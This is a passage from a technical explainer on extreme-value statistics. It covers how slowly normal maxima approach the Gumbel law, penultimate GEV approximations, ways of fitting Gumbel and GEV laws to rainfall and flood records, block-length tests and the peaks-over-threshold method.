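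The continuous parent with 1 − F(x) = 1/log x fails for a different reason. Its h(x) is x log x, whose slope, 1 + log x, grows without limit instead of approaching any ξ. The median of the largest of 1,000 trials has 627 digits, and the middle 80% of such maxima range from about 10^189 to about 10^4,122. Shifting and rescaling can't give maxima this spread out a stable limiting distribution. Taking logarithms first solves the problem, because log x has a Pareto tail with α = 1, so the rescaled maximum of the logarithms approaches the Fréchet law.

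### How slowly normal maxima converge

The usual measure of the limit law's error is the largest gap, over all x, between the true distribution function of the rescaled maximum and the Gumbel distribution function. For the exponential distribution, this gap is about 0.27/n for n trials, or 0.0003 for 1,000 trials.

Convergence is far slower for normal trials. Fisher and Tippett wrote in 1928 that their maxima approach the limit with "extreme slowness", and Peter Hall quantified this in 1979. *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (Gasull, Jolis and Utzet, 2013) summarises his theorem. With suitable constants a_n and b_n, the largest gap between the distribution of the rescaled maximum of n trials and the Gumbel distribution lies between C/log n and 3/log n for some positive C, and no choice of constants makes it shrink faster than 1/log n. Squaring the number of trials therefore only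 halves the error. Hall's upper bound is too loose to be much use, since it exceeds 1 for up to 20 trials and is still 0.43 for 1,000.

Most textbooks use the explicit constants that Bovier derives. Lei, Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, found the exact leading term of the error for them:

largest gap ≈ (log log n)²/(16e log n)

This leading term is 0.0124 for 1,000 trials and 0.0115 for a million, so increasing the number of trials a thousandfold reduces it by less than a tenth. The actual error at these sample sizes is larger because the omitted terms shrink only slightly faster than the leading term. Direct calculation for 1,000 trials gives a largest gap of 0.048, about four times the leading term. A fuller expansion that Lei and colleagues derive while proving their theorem gives 0.046 for 1,000 trials and 0.031 for a million.

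Better constants narrow the gap. Gasull and colleagues take b_n to be the exact level that a normal trial exceeds with probability 1/n and set a_n = b_n/(1 + b_n²). They prove that the gap is then below 1/log n for n of at least 5, and they compute it to be 0.015 for 1,000 trials and still 0.005 for ten billion.

Even a gap of 0.015 is a poor guarantee for an engineer. It is 15 times the probability of exceeding the 1,000-year level, so a law could meet this standard and be useless for estimating that level. The largest gap usually occurs in the middle of the distribution or below it, whereas she cares about the far upper end. For 1,000 normal trials, the 99.9 percent point of the maximum, the level that it exceeds with probability 0.001, comes out as follows:

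| Gumbel law for 1,000 normal trials | Largest gap in probability | 99.9% point |
|---|---|---|
| Usual explicit constants | 0.048 | 4.97 |
| Hall's constants | 0.053 | 5.33 |
| Gasull and colleagues' constants | 0.015 | 5.11 |
| Exact distribution | 0 | 4.75 |

The constants that give the smallest overall gap do not give the smallest error in the tail. All three versions overestimate the 99.9 percent point. With the usual constants, the level that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being exceeded under the Gumbel law has a true chance of about 1 in 3,100.

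Zhu and Xiao, in *Improved Convergence Rates of Normal Extremes*, found the same conflict in simulations of the squared maximum. Hall's constants give a faster theoretical convergence rate than the usual ones, but they were consistently less accurate in the upper tail, even for samples of 100,000. With Hall's constants, no sample size up to a million brought the probability of exceeding a high Gumbel quantile within 10 percent of its nominal value.

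Changing the variable can speed up convergence. The square of a normal variable has a tail that falls almost exponentially, so its maxima converge much faster. Hall showed in 1980 that the error for squared normal maxima can shrink like 1/(log n)², and Zhu and Xiao reach 1/(log n)³ by applying a further transformation. In their simulations, the distribution of the transformed maximum is almost indistinguishable from the Gumbel law with only 200 trials. This is useful for statistical tests based on the largest of many approximately normal quantities. It doesn't help with floods, because choosing the transformation requires knowing the parent distribution's tail, and a hydrologist who knew that could calculate F^n directly.

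### The penultimate approximation

Fisher and Tippett also observed that, although normal maxima approach the Gumbel law in the limit, a reversed Weibull law fits them much better at any finite n. Using the reversed Weibull law is a partial remedy that requires no change of variable. The von Mises function h explains why it fits better.

Smith and Weissman derive an exact formula for the tail above a level u. For each x there is some point y between u and u + x h(u) such that

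(1 − F(u + x h(u)))/(1 − F(u)) = (1 + x h'(y))^(−1/h'(y))

The right-hand side is the tail that belongs to a GEV distribution with shape h'(y). The Gumbel law replaces h'(y) with its limit of zero. If u is the typical maximum b_n, however, y isn't far above b_n, and h'(b_n) is a better guess than zero. This gives the *penultimate approximation*, a GEV distribution with location b_n, scale h(b_n) and the shape

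ξ_n = h'(b_n)

The shape changes with n and reaches zero only in the limit. For the normal distribution, h'(x) is about −1/x² and b_n² is about 2 log n, so ξ_n ≈ −1/(2 log n). For the tail exp(−x^k), b_n is (log n)^(1/k), and

ξ_n = (1 − k)/(k log n)

According to Lugrin, Davison and Tawn (2019), *Penultimate analysis of the conditional multivariate extremes tail model*, the error of the ordinary limit law has order ξ_n − ξ for a broad class of parent distributions. Using ξ_n in place of ξ reduces the error to order (ξ_n − ξ)². For normal trials, the error improves from order 1/log n to order 1/(log n)², a rate Cohen first proved in 1982.

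The penultimate approximation is much more accurate than the Gumbel law even for modest samples. For 1,000 normal trials, ξ_n is −0.082, and the largest gap in probability is about 0.002, compared with 0.018 for the Gumbel law with the same location and scale. In the upper tail, the penultimate approximation gives a 99.9 percent point of 4.65, which is 0.10 too low, while the Gumbel law gives 5.14, which is 0.39 too high. The penultimate estimate is too low because ξ_n is the slope of h at a typical maximum, and the slope is closer to zero higher up, where the 99.9 percent point lies.

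Smith and Weissman conclude that fitting all three GEV parameters is better even when the theoretical limit is the Gumbel law, and they say results like these led to the Gumbel law's "virtual disappearance" from practical extreme-value analysis. Their argument is convincing for large samples of maxima, but 50 annual maxima may not be enough to estimate the third parameter, ξ, well, and a poor estimate can do more harm than wrongly fixing ξ at zero.

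Piterbarg and Scherbakova go further, constructing a sequence of approximations whose error shrinks like 1/n for every parent in the Gumbel domain that has no upper limit. But each approximation uses the tail of the parent itself, so it is mainly a tool for theorists. The penultimate approximation is easier to apply because the analyst can estimate the shape from the data without knowing h.

### The error can go either way

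The sign of ξ_n decides whether the Gumbel law overestimates or underestimates rare events. Here are its values for five parents, all of them in the Gumbel domain:

| Parent | 365 trials | 1,000 trials | 1,000,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail exp(1 − 1/(1 − x)), ceiling at 1 | −0.29 | −0.25 | −0.13 |
| Normal | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Exponential | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tail exp(−√x) | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
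| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

When ξ_n is negative, the true tail of the maximum falls faster than the Gumbel tail, so the Gumbel law overestimates rare levels. A dam designed for those levels costs more than it needs to, but it is safe. When ξ_n is positive, the Gumbel law underestimates rare levels, which is dangerous.

For 1,000 trials with the tail exp(−√x), the case k = 0.5, the typical maximum b_n is 47.7 and the scale h(b_n) is 13.8. The Gumbel law then gives a 99.9 percent point of 143, but the exact value is 191. The maximum exceeds 143 with a probability of about 1 in 157, so a structure designed for a 1-in-1,000 event would fail more than six times as often as intended. Using the penultimate shape of 0.14 raises the estimate to 212. This is too high, for the same reason that the correction for normal trials went too far, but the error is less than half the Gumbel error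 and on the safe side. If daily rainfall has a tail of this kind, its annual maxima will look heavy-tailed even though their final limit is the Gumbel law.

The lognormal distribution is even more troublesome, because its ξ_n shrinks only like 1/√(log n). The sign of ξ_n can also depend on σ. For 1,000 trials with σ = 0.25, ξ_n is −0.008, and the Gumbel law is a very good approximation. With σ = 1, ξ_n is 0.21, and a sample of maxima would look very much like one from a Fréchet law. So an analyst can't determine the size, or even the direction, of the Gumbel law's error from the parent's family alone.

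### How many trials are enough?

The penultimate shape leads to a rough rule. When ξ_n is small, the chance that the maximum exceeds a high level b_n + a_n x is approximately

e^(−x) × (1 + ξ_n x²/2)

The factor e^(−x) is the Gumbel approximation, and ξ_n x²/2 is its relative error. This error grows with the square of x, so a sample large enough for moderately rare events can be far too small for very rare ones. For an event with probability 1/T under the Gumbel law, x is roughly log T.

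No single sample size is large enough for every parent distribution in the Gumbel domain of attraction. If the trials are normal and the Gumbel probability must be within 10 percent of the true one, each maximum must come from about 300,000 trials for a 1-in-10 event, about 10^23 for a 1-in-100 event, and about 10^52 for a 1-in-1,000 event. With the tail exp(−√x), ξ_n is twice as large in absolute value, so log n must double, which squares these sample sizes. With exponential trials, a few hundred are more than enough.

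The rule assumes that the engineer calculates a_n and b_n from a known parent distribution. In practice she fits the location and scale to observed maxima, which brings the Gumbel curve closer to the true one over the range of the data. The error in that range can become too small to notice, but it grows when she extrapolates, because the two curves diverge beyond the highest observation.

More years of data don't remove this error, because n is the number of trials behind each maximum. For annual maxima of daily values, n is 365 whether the record covers 50 years or 500, and the effective number is smaller because daily flows are dependent. A longer record lets the hydrologist estimate the Gumbel parameters more precisely, but if ξ_n is 0.17, the fitted curve will still have the wrong shape. To increase n, she would have to take maxima over longer blocks, and a 50-year record contains only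 ten blocks of five years.

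## How is the law fitted to data and extrapolated?

Suppose a rain gauge has run for 50 years. A hydrologist keeps the wettest day of each year, which gives her 50 annual maxima with a mean of 60 mm and a standard deviation s of 20 mm. (Whether a year is the right block length is a separate question.) She sets the mean and standard deviation of the Gumbel law, μ + 0.577σ and πσ/√6, equal to the sample values and solves for the parameters:

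σ = s√6/π = 15.6 mm

μ = mean − 0.577σ = 60 − 9.0 = 51.0 mm

This is the *method of moments*. The fitted law then gives the T-year return level:

x_T = μ − σ log(−log(1 − 1/T))

For T = 100, −log(−log 0.99) is 4.60, so the level is 51.0 + 15.6 × 4.60, or about 123 mm. For T = 1,000, the multiplier is 6.91 and the level is about 159 mm. The arithmetic is quick, and most of the work is checking whether the Gumbel law suits the record and estimating how far off the 123 mm might be.

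### Gumbel probability paper

The traditional check is a plot. If p is the probability that an annual maximum stays at or below x, then the Gumbel law implies

−log(−log p) = (x − μ)/σ

The left-hand side is the *reduced variate*. When an analyst plots x vertically against the reduced variate, a Gumbel distribution becomes a straight line with slope σ and height μ at zero. Gumbel probability paper has a horizontal axis spaced by the reduced variate. Before computers, an engineer could plot the record on it, draw a line through the points with a ruler, and read off the 100-year level at a reduced variate of 4.60.

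Each observed maximum needs a value of p, called its *plotting position*. Rank the n maxima from the smallest (k = 1) to the largest (k = n). The obvious choice, p = k/n, gives the largest a p of 1 and an infinite reduced variate, so analysts adjust it. University of Plymouth's *Probability plotting positions/estimators* lists 13 formulas. Three reasonable choices put the highest of 50 maxima in quite different places:

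| Plotting position | p for the highest of 50 | Implied return period | Reduced variate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, k/(n + 1) | 0.980 | 51 years | 3.92 |
| Median of the true p | 0.986 | 73 years | 4.28 |
| Gringorten, (k − 0.44)/(n + 0.12) | 0.989 | 90 years | 4.49 |

Next year is as likely as any of the past 50 to be the wettest of the 51, so the chance of a new record is 1/51, which is the Weibull value. Makkonen (2006), in *Plotting positions in extreme value analysis*, argues that this formula is the only correct one for return periods, and that many building codes need updating because other formulas make extreme events look too rare. Gringorten's formula plots the highest point at its average position if the line is right, since the largest of 50 reduced variates has a mean of log 50 + 0.577, or 4.49. Mackay and Jonathan, in *Sampling Properties and Empirical Estimates of Extreme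 Events*, prefer the median because converting probabilities to return periods preserves the median but not the mean. The mean return period of the highest observation is infinite.

These rules serve different purposes, and none is best for all of them. The choice matters most when fitting the line to the plotted points. The Weibull formula moves the highest points to the left, which steepens the line and raises the extrapolated levels. However, the differences between the rules are small compared with the effect of chance. The sampling distribution that Mackay and Jonathan give implies a 90 percent probability that the true return period of the highest of 50 maxima lies between 17 and 975 years.

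Gumbel fitted the line by least squares with the Weibull positions, which leads to correction factors that depend on n. Koutsoyiannis gives convenient approximations to them in *Typical distribution functions in geophysics, hydrology and water resources*. For our record they yield σ = 17.2 and μ = 50.6, and a 100-year level of 130 mm instead of 123. Koutsoyiannis calls the results safer than those of the method of moments, and they are safer in the sense of being higher. But Lettenmaier and Burges (1982), in *Gumbel's Extreme Value I Distribution*, found that Gumbel's factors give poor estimates, and that the constants for an infinite sample, which the method of moments uses, do much better. An engineer who wants a safety margin can add it explicitly rather than rely on a correction factor.

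If the maxima follow a GEV distribution with a shape ξ other than zero, the plot curves. With y for the reduced variate, the curve is

x = μ + σ(e^(ξy) − 1)/ξ

The curve on a Gumbel plot bends upwards when the shape parameter ξ is positive and flattens towards a ceiling when ξ is negative. A kink can mean that two kinds of storm produce the maxima, each with its own distribution.

A curve is usually hard to see in 50 points. A shape parameter of 0.1 would raise our line by 14 mm at the Weibull position of the highest point. But the highest of 50 draws from an exact Gumbel law has a standard deviation of 20 mm, so a deviation of 14 mm could easily be due to chance. Koutsoyiannis warns that records of typical length can make the Gumbel law look suitable when it isn't. A straight plot is therefore only weak evidence for the law, though a badly bent one is good evidence against it.

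### L-moments

The standard deviation squares each deviation from the mean, so one very large value can dominate it. *L-moments* avoid this by using differences between ranked values. Stedinger, Vogel and Foufoula-Georgiou, in *Frequency Analysis of Extreme Events*, define the first three as follows:

- λ₁ is the mean.
- λ₂ is half the expected difference between the larger and the smaller of two random draws.
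- λ₃ is one third of the expected value of (largest − 2 × middle + smallest) in three random draws.

The ratio λ₃/λ₂ is the *L-skewness*, which is zero for a symmetric distribution. For the Gumbel law, λ₂ = σ log 2 and the L-skewness is 0.170. If two years picked at random from our record differ by 21.6 mm on average, then λ₂ is half that, 10.8 mm, and σ is 10.8/0.693, or 15.6 mm again. The location is still the mean minus 0.577σ.

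Suppose the wettest day on record brought 117 mm, but a clerk enters it as 167. The standard deviation rises by 19 percent, but λ₂ rises by only 9 percent. The estimated 100-year level rises from 123 mm to 135 mm under the method of moments and to about 130 mm under L-moments. L-moments therefore reduce the error from a bad value but don't eliminate it. Their lower sensitivity is a drawback if the 167 mm was real, because the estimate then responds less to a genuine extreme.

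The advantage is greater for measures of shape. Stedinger and colleagues describe the ordinary sample skewness as highly biased and highly variable in small samples, while its L-moment counterpart is almost unbiased.

### Maximum likelihood

The *likelihood* of a pair (μ, σ) is the probability density that the Gumbel law with those parameters assigns to the whole record, which for independent years is the product of 50 densities. The *maximum likelihood* estimate is the pair that makes this product largest. Setting the slopes of its logarithm to zero gives, for σ,

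σ = mean − (Σ x_i e^(−x_i/σ))/(Σ e^(−x_i/σ))

Since σ appears on both sides, a computer has to solve the equation by repeated approximation. The fraction is a weighted average of the maxima, and the low ones get nearly all the weight. In our record, a year with a maximum of 35 mm counts about 190 times as much as one with 117 mm. This weighting is efficient if the Gumbel law holds over the whole range, but if the lowest maxima follow a different pattern, they distort the estimate of the highest ones.

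When the law does hold, maximum likelihood is the most precise of the three methods in large samples. Suppose that all of them give 51.0 and 15.6 mm for our record, which real data would do only approximately. The standard errors, by the usual large-sample formulas, are:

| Method | 100-year level, 123 mm | 1,000-year level, 159 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Moments, Gumbel | 11.1 mm | 16.4 mm |
| L-moments, Gumbel | 9.9 mm | 14.4 mm |
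| Maximum likelihood, Gumbel | 8.9 mm | 12.8 mm |
| Maximum likelihood, GEV with ξ estimated | 15.9 mm | 34.7 mm |

The method of moments would need about 78 years of data to estimate the 100-year level as precisely as maximum likelihood does from 50. Lettenmaier and Burges call maximum likelihood's improvement over the best moment estimators modest, and found it most significant for short records and long return periods. The difference in the last row of the table is much larger.

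### What the standard error covers

The 11.1 mm for the method of moments comes from a short calculation. Write the return level as the mean plus k standard deviations, where k = (122.7 − 60)/20 = 3.14. The sampling variance of this sum is approximately

(s²/n)(1 + 1.1396k + 1.1k²)

The 1 comes from the uncertainty in the mean and the 1.1k² from the uncertainty in the standard deviation. The middle term, whose coefficient is the Gumbel skewness, arises because the two errors tend to go together, since a few unusually wet years raise both estimates. For our record, s²/n is 8 and the bracket is 15.4, of which 10.8 comes from the standard deviation. The variance is 123, and its square root is 11.1 mm.

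An approximate 95 percent confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 101 to 144 mm for the 100-year level and 127 to 191 mm for the 1,000-year level. Shorter records give less precise estimates. Koutsoyiannis applies the same formula to 20 annual floods on the river Evinos in Greece and estimates the 100-year flood at 955 cubic metres per second, with an interval from 642 to 1,268, so the upper end is about twice the lower.

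These intervals all assume that the annual maxima follow a Gumbel law. They account for the error in μ and σ from having only 50 years of data, but not the error from choosing the wrong curve, which can be far larger. Katz and colleagues give an example from Fort Collins, Colorado, where 4.63 inches of rain fell on one day in July 1997. They fitted models to the earlier daily rainfall, from 1900 to 1996. The storm was roughly a 51-year event under the GEV model and a 562-year event under the corresponding Gumbel model.

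### Estimating the shape as well

The obvious remedy is to estimate ξ too. With L-moments, the estimate depends only on the L-skewness. Stedinger and colleagues give an approximate formula, here with the sign changed to match the convention used for ξ:

ξ ≈ −7.859c − 2.955c², where c = 2/(3 + L-skewness) − log 2/log 3

An L-skewness of 0.170 makes c zero and returns the Gumbel law. An L-skewness of 0.22 gives ξ = 0.08.

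If the true shape ξ is zero, its L-moment estimate has a variance of about 0.5633/n. With 50 years of data the standard error is 0.106, so a test at the 5 percent level rejects the Gumbel law only if the estimate is above 0.21 or below −0.21. Many values between these limits would greatly change the 1,000-year level. Rydén (2022), in *A tale of two stations*, shows how much the outcome depends on the length of the record. Two gauges on the Torne river in northern Sweden both gave an estimated ξ of −0.16. The 109-year record led to a clear rejection of the Gumbel law (p = 0.018) but the 35-year record did not (p = 0.24), so failing to reject the law after 35 years is a poor reason to adopt it.

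Estimating ξ by maximum likelihood, instead of fixing it at zero, raises the standard error of our 100-year level from 8.9 to 15.9 mm, even if the estimate is exactly zero. The standard error of the 1,000-year level rises from 12.8 to 34.7 mm. The increase is larger at 1,000 years because an error in ξ changes the return level by roughly σy²/2 times the error, where y is the reduced variate, while an error in σ changes it by y times the error.

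The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate would put the 100-year level between 92 and 154 mm, but its symmetry is misleading. With μ and σ held fixed, changing ξ from 0 to 0.2 raises the level by 46 mm, while changing it to −0.2 lowers the level by only 25 mm. A 100-year level of 86 mm, 37 mm below the estimate, is also hardly credible, because about five of the 50 years would already have exceeded it. A level of 160 mm is just as far above the estimate but much harder to rule out, since a 50-year record could easily contain no day that wet.

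*Profile likelihood* produces an interval that reflects this asymmetry. The analyst rewrites the GEV distribution so that the 100-year level replaces μ as one of the three parameters. For a candidate level, say 150 mm, she finds the σ and ξ that maximize the likelihood with the level fixed at 150 mm. Repeating this for many candidates gives a curve of the highest attainable log-likelihood at each level. The 95 percent interval consists of all levels whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the peak (half of 3.84, the 95 percent point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom). For return levels, the curve usually falls more slowly above the peak than below it, so the interval extends further up than down. An engineer who sees only "123 ± 31 mm" would underestimate how high the true level might be.

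The theory behind such intervals holds only under certain conditions. Dombry (2013), in *Maximum likelihood estimators for the extreme value index*, proved that maximum likelihood estimates converge to the true values if ξ is above −1 and the blocks lengthen faster than the logarithm of their number, even though real block maxima follow the GEV law only approximately. Richard Smith showed in 1985 that the normal approximation requires ξ above −1/2. For rainfall and floods, ξ is rarely near either limit.

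Maximum likelihood can badly misestimate the shape ξ from a short record. Katz and colleagues cite a sample of 15 values that Martins and Stedinger generated with a true shape of 0.2, for which maximum likelihood returned 2.48. With our μ and σ, a shape of 2.48 would imply a 100-year daily rainfall of over 500 metres. Because of such errors, studies in the 1980s found that L-moments did better than maximum likelihood on samples of 15 or 25. Part of this advantage comes from an implicit limit on the shape, since L-moments exist only if the mean is finite, which requires ξ below 1. When Coles and Dixon imposed the same limit on maximum likelihood, it did about as well as L-moments or better. Katz and colleagues use maximum likelihood despite its behaviour in small samples because it extends easily to parameters that change with time or season.

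They recommend the *bootstrap* for more realistic standard errors when records are short. The analyst draws 50 values at random, with replacement, from the 50 maxima, refits the distribution, and repeats this many times. The spread of the refitted return levels estimates the standard error. The method is weaker for extremes because no resample can contain a value above the highest on record.

### Priors on the shape

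If 50 years of data can't determine ξ, other gauges may help. A *Bayesian* analysis starts from a *prior*, a distribution that expresses which values of ξ are plausible before we look at the record, and multiplies it by the likelihood. The result is the *posterior*, a compromise between the two. Martins and Stedinger proposed a prior for hydrology in 2000 that restricts ξ to between −0.5 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.12. Suppose our record by itself gives ξ = 0 with a standard error of 0.10. Weighting the two by their precision gives about 0.04, and the uncertainty falls from 0.10 to 0.08. The 100-year level rises to roughly 130 mm.

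*Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (Britto and Bean, 2026) applies the idea to the snow loads that engineers design roofs to bear. Its prior for the shape ξ is based on published shapes for rain and snowfall, and the prior's mean falls from about 0.12 where snow is light to about 0.02 where it builds up all winter. In simulations with 50 maxima and a true ξ of 0.10, the root-mean-square error in ξ was 0.06 for the paper's method, compared with 0.11 for L-moments and 0.13 for maximum likelihood. With only 15 maxima, the errors were 0.04, 0.23 and 0.33, respectively.

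The error is smaller with less data, which is a warning sign. With 15 maxima, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, which happens to be centred near the true value. All the simulated shapes lie between −0.05 and 0.20, values that are likely under the prior, so the simulations don't test the method at a truly unusual site. Britto and Bean acknowledge the bias towards the prior mean but consider it useful because design loads require severe extrapolation.

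They then fitted the model to data from 9,715 stations in the United States and Canada. About 5 percent gave a ξ outside the range from −0.1 to 0.23, and for these they refitted the model with a very narrow prior just inside the nearer limit, which nearly fixes ξ in advance. The method raised the design snow load for Duluth, Minnesota, from the 3.27 kilopascals given by plain L-moments to 3.94, and lowered the load for Denver from 2.71 to 2.18. A prior that lowers a design load needs stronger justification than one that raises it, because a roof designed for too small a load can collapse.

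### Robust fitting

Another approach uses every value in the site's own record but gives less weight to those that fit poorly. Huet and Prosdocimi (2025), in *Robust and efficient estimation for the Generalized Extreme-Value distribution*, weight each observation by its fitted density raised to a small power α, so very improbable values count for little. With α = 0, the method is ordinary maximum likelihood. On clean simulated samples with ξ between −0.4 and 0.4, using α = 0.1 increased the average error by no more than about 4 percent.

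Their main application is to British rivers where a few years had almost no flood at all. These low values can distort the estimate of the largest floods, because one GEV curve has to fit both ends. A long lower tail pulls ξ down, which shortens the upper tail. US guidelines recommend removing such years before fitting, and Huet and Prosdocimi use maximum likelihood without them as their reference. These are their estimates of the 100-year flood in cubic metres per second:

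| Gauging station | Maximum likelihood, all years | Robust fit, α = 0.3 | Reference, low years removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69028 | 302 | 334 | 382 |
| 71011 | 153 | 159 | 160 |
| 50014 | 57 | 61 | 80 |
| 10001 | 98 | 95 | 103 |

At station 69028, the robust fit closes about 40 percent of the gap to the reference. It closes nearly all of a small gap at 71011 and little of a large one at 50014, but at 10001 it moves away from the reference. The reference is also uncertain, since its ξ of 0.19 at 69028 has a standard error of 0.18. The method is a reasonable safeguard that loses little accuracy on clean data, but the results from these four rivers don't establish that it predicts large floods better. It would also give less weight to a genuine record flood that was improbable under the fitted curve, so an engineer should check which years it has down-weighted.

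### The largest value in many years

Sometimes the hydrologist wants to predict the largest value in N years rather than a threshold such as the return level. By max-stability, the N-year maximum has the same scale as the annual maximum, and its location is larger by σ log N. For our gauge and N = 100, the location is 51.0 + 15.6 × 4.61, or 123 mm, almost exactly the 100-year level. The mean is 9 mm higher, at 132 mm, so the largest value in a century is on average above the 100-year level. For N = 1,000 the mean is 168 mm.

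Under the fitted law, the largest value in a century has a 90 percent chance of lying between 106 and 169 mm. A designer who wants only a 5 percent chance of exceedance in 100 years therefore needs to plan for 169 mm, which is the 1,950-year return level.

That range treats μ and σ as known. The largest value has a standard deviation of 20 mm for every N, and the error in the fitted location adds to this spread. For the coming century, the location fitted by the method of moments has a standard error of 11 mm. The coming century is independent of the past record, so the variances add, and the combined standard deviation is √(400 + 123), or about 23 mm. As N grows, the natural spread stays the same, but the error in σ is multiplied by log N. Beyond about 5,000 years, the fitting error is larger than the natural spread, even if the Gumbel law is exactly right.

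## How long should the blocks be, and are thresholds better?

So far the hydrologist has kept the wettest day of each year, but the limit theorem doesn't require one-year blocks. Monthly maxima would give her 600 values to fit instead of 50, but each would be the largest of fewer trials, so the GEV approximation would be worse. Longer blocks improve the approximation but leave her with few maxima.

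The bias from short blocks can be large. If daily values again have the tail exp(−√x), the true 100-year level is 110. The penultimate GEV for the maximum of 30 days has a shape of 0.29, and extrapolating it by max-stability gives a 100-year level of 175. For the maximum of 365 days, the shape is 0.17 and the estimate is 117.

Monthly blocks give twelve times as many maxima as annual blocks, but at our rain gauge they would reduce the standard error of the 100-year level by only a third, from 15.9 mm to 10.5 mm, if a GEV with ξ near zero held exactly for the monthly maxima and the seasons made no difference. The reduction is this small because monthly maxima are lower, so estimating the 100-year level from them requires further extrapolation.

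### Testing a block length

In *How Long Should a Block Be?*, Belzile and Davison use max-stability to test whether blocks are long enough. Suppose an analyst has daily maximum wind gusts and wants to know whether one-day blocks are long enough. She groups the days into pairs. If the daily values follow a GEV distribution, the larger value in each pair must follow a GEV with the same shape and a location and scale that max-stability determines. The smaller value must follow the daily GEV, cut off at the larger one. She fits the data once with this constraint and once allowing the larger values to depart from it. A likelihood-ratio test shows whether the second fit is better by more than chance would explain.

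The simplest version of the test has one free parameter, ω, and treats the maximum of m values as if it were the maximum of ωm values. Other versions let the location and scale vary, or all three parameters. In simulations, the one-parameter version detected departures most often, even when the true departure had a different form, and it had high power with only 25 pairs. The three-parameter version wrongly rejected a correct model in 8 to 9 percent of samples of that size, instead of the intended 5 percent.

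The main example is the Cheeseboro weather station in Southern California, with 921 daily maximum gusts from 1 January to 1 February in the years 1996 to 2026. The highest is 92 miles per hour. A GEV fitted to one-day blocks predicts 50-year maxima far above that record and greatly overestimates the 20 largest observations. The fits to blocks of four days and longer roughly agree with each other and predict milder extremes.

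All three versions of the test reject one-day blocks decisively. They also reject two-day blocks against four-day blocks, with p-values of 0.014, 0.047 and less than 0.001. The p-values for four-day blocks are 0.38, 0.55 and 0.16, so Belzile and Davison use that block length. The fitted median of the 50-year maximum is 86.7 miles per hour, with a 95 percent interval from 83.1 to 105.1. Since the station has already recorded 92 miles per hour, a designer should pay more attention to the upper end of that interval than to the median.

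Annual blocks passed the test on the River Thames at Kingston, which has 142 annual maxima. The annual fit implies that two-year maxima have a location of 342 and a scale of 92 cubic metres per second, and fitting the two-year maxima directly gives 338 and 97. Both fits give a shape of −0.06.

At Abisko in northern Sweden, 69.9 mm of summer rain over three days can trigger landslides. The test rejected one-week blocks (p < 0.001) but not four-week blocks. The estimated chance of exceeding this level in a given summer was 0.93 percent with four-week blocks and 0.77 percent with whole-summer blocks. Both 95 percent intervals run from less than 0.2 percent to about 3 percent, so the choice between these two block lengths hardly matters here.

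An analyst might prefer very long blocks to be safe. Belzile and Davison calculate what this costs if the shorter blocks already follow a GEV. Keeping only the largest of every m values reduces the overall efficiency of the three parameter estimates to

1/m^(1 + 2ξ/3)

Under the Gumbel law this efficiency is 1/m, so the maximum of 12 values gives only as much information about the parameters as one original value. With ξ = 0.2 the efficiency falls to about 1/17. Estimates of high quantiles lose much less precision, because a fairly high quantile lies within the range of the maxima, whereas the parameters describe the original values, most of which lie below the maxima. For the level that one original value exceeds with probability 1/20, using all the data instead of the largest of every 12 values shortens the confidence interval by only 20 to 30 percent.

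They therefore recommend starting with the shortest reasonable block and lengthening it until the test no longer rejects max-stability. This rule is sensible, but passing the test doesn't show that it is safe to extrapolate far. They find that a GEV fits the maximum of 30 normal trials almost perfectly, but its tail is visibly wrong when extrapolated to the maximum of 300. The test also requires stationary data, which is why the Cheeseboro analysis covers only one month of the year.

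Faranda, Lucarini and colleagues (2011) found much stricter requirements in *Numerical convergence of the block-maxima approach to the Generalized Extreme Value distribution*. They generated ten million values from simple chaotic systems whose limiting GEV parameters they could calculate. Their fits recovered these parameters reliably only with more than 1,000 maxima, each taken from more than 1,000 values. Collecting that many annual maxima would take more than 1,000 years, longer than any river gauge has run. However, a hydrologist only needs a GEV that works at the block length in use, which is easier to find than the limiting shape.

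Some data have no natural blocks, such as surface scans of 3D-printed metal parts, where the deepest notch may start a crack. Irfan, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) automate the choice of block size for such data in *Multi-objective Bayesian optimization for blocking in extreme value analysis*. Their algorithm searches for block sizes that give both a good Gumbel fit to the maxima and a small error in predicting the largest one. In their case study, the block size with the smallest prediction error on the original data did worse on new data than other candidates. The method assumes a Gumbel distribution throughout, so it can't be used to test whether the shape parameter differs from zero.

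### Exceedances over a threshold

Block maxima also discard useful data. If one year has storms of 90, 85 and 80 mm and the next has a maximum of 35 mm, the analyst keeps the 35 but throws away the 85 and 80. The alternative, called *peaks over threshold*, is to choose a high threshold u and analyse every value above it.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from the mid-1970s, gives the limit law for the amounts by which values exceed the threshold. If the parent distribution of Y is in the domain of attraction of a GEV with shape ξ, there is a scale σ_u for each threshold such that, as u approaches the upper end of the parent's range,

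P(Y − u > σ_u x | Y > u) → (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)

The converse also holds, so the same parents have a limit under both methods. For a high threshold, the exceedance X = Y − u therefore approximately follows the *generalised Pareto distribution (GPD)*:

P(X ≤ x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ_u)^(−1/ξ) for x > 0

When ξ is zero, this is the exponential distribution 1 − e^(−x/σ_u). When ξ is negative, no exceedance can be larger than −σ_u/ξ. The theorem is closely related to the penultimate approximation, which is based on a formula of the same form for the tail above a level u.

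If exceedances of a threshold u follow a GPD, then exceedances of any higher threshold v also follow one, with the same ξ and scale σ_u + ξ(v − u). This stability property justifies extrapolating from threshold exceedances, as max-stability does for block maxima.

To get from exceedances to annual maxima, the analyst also needs to know how often they occur. When exceedances are rare and independent, the number in a year approximately follows a Poisson distribution with some mean λ. The number above a higher level x is then also Poisson, with mean λ(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ_u)^(−1/ξ). The annual maximum stays at or below x if this number is zero, which has probability

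G(x) = exp(−λ(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ_u)^(−1/ξ))

This is the GEV distribution with the same shape ξ, scale σ = σ_u λ^ξ and location μ = u + σ_u(λ^ξ − 1)/ξ. When ξ is zero, σ equals σ_u and μ equals u + σ log λ, so a Poisson number of exponential exceedances produces Gumbel annual maxima.

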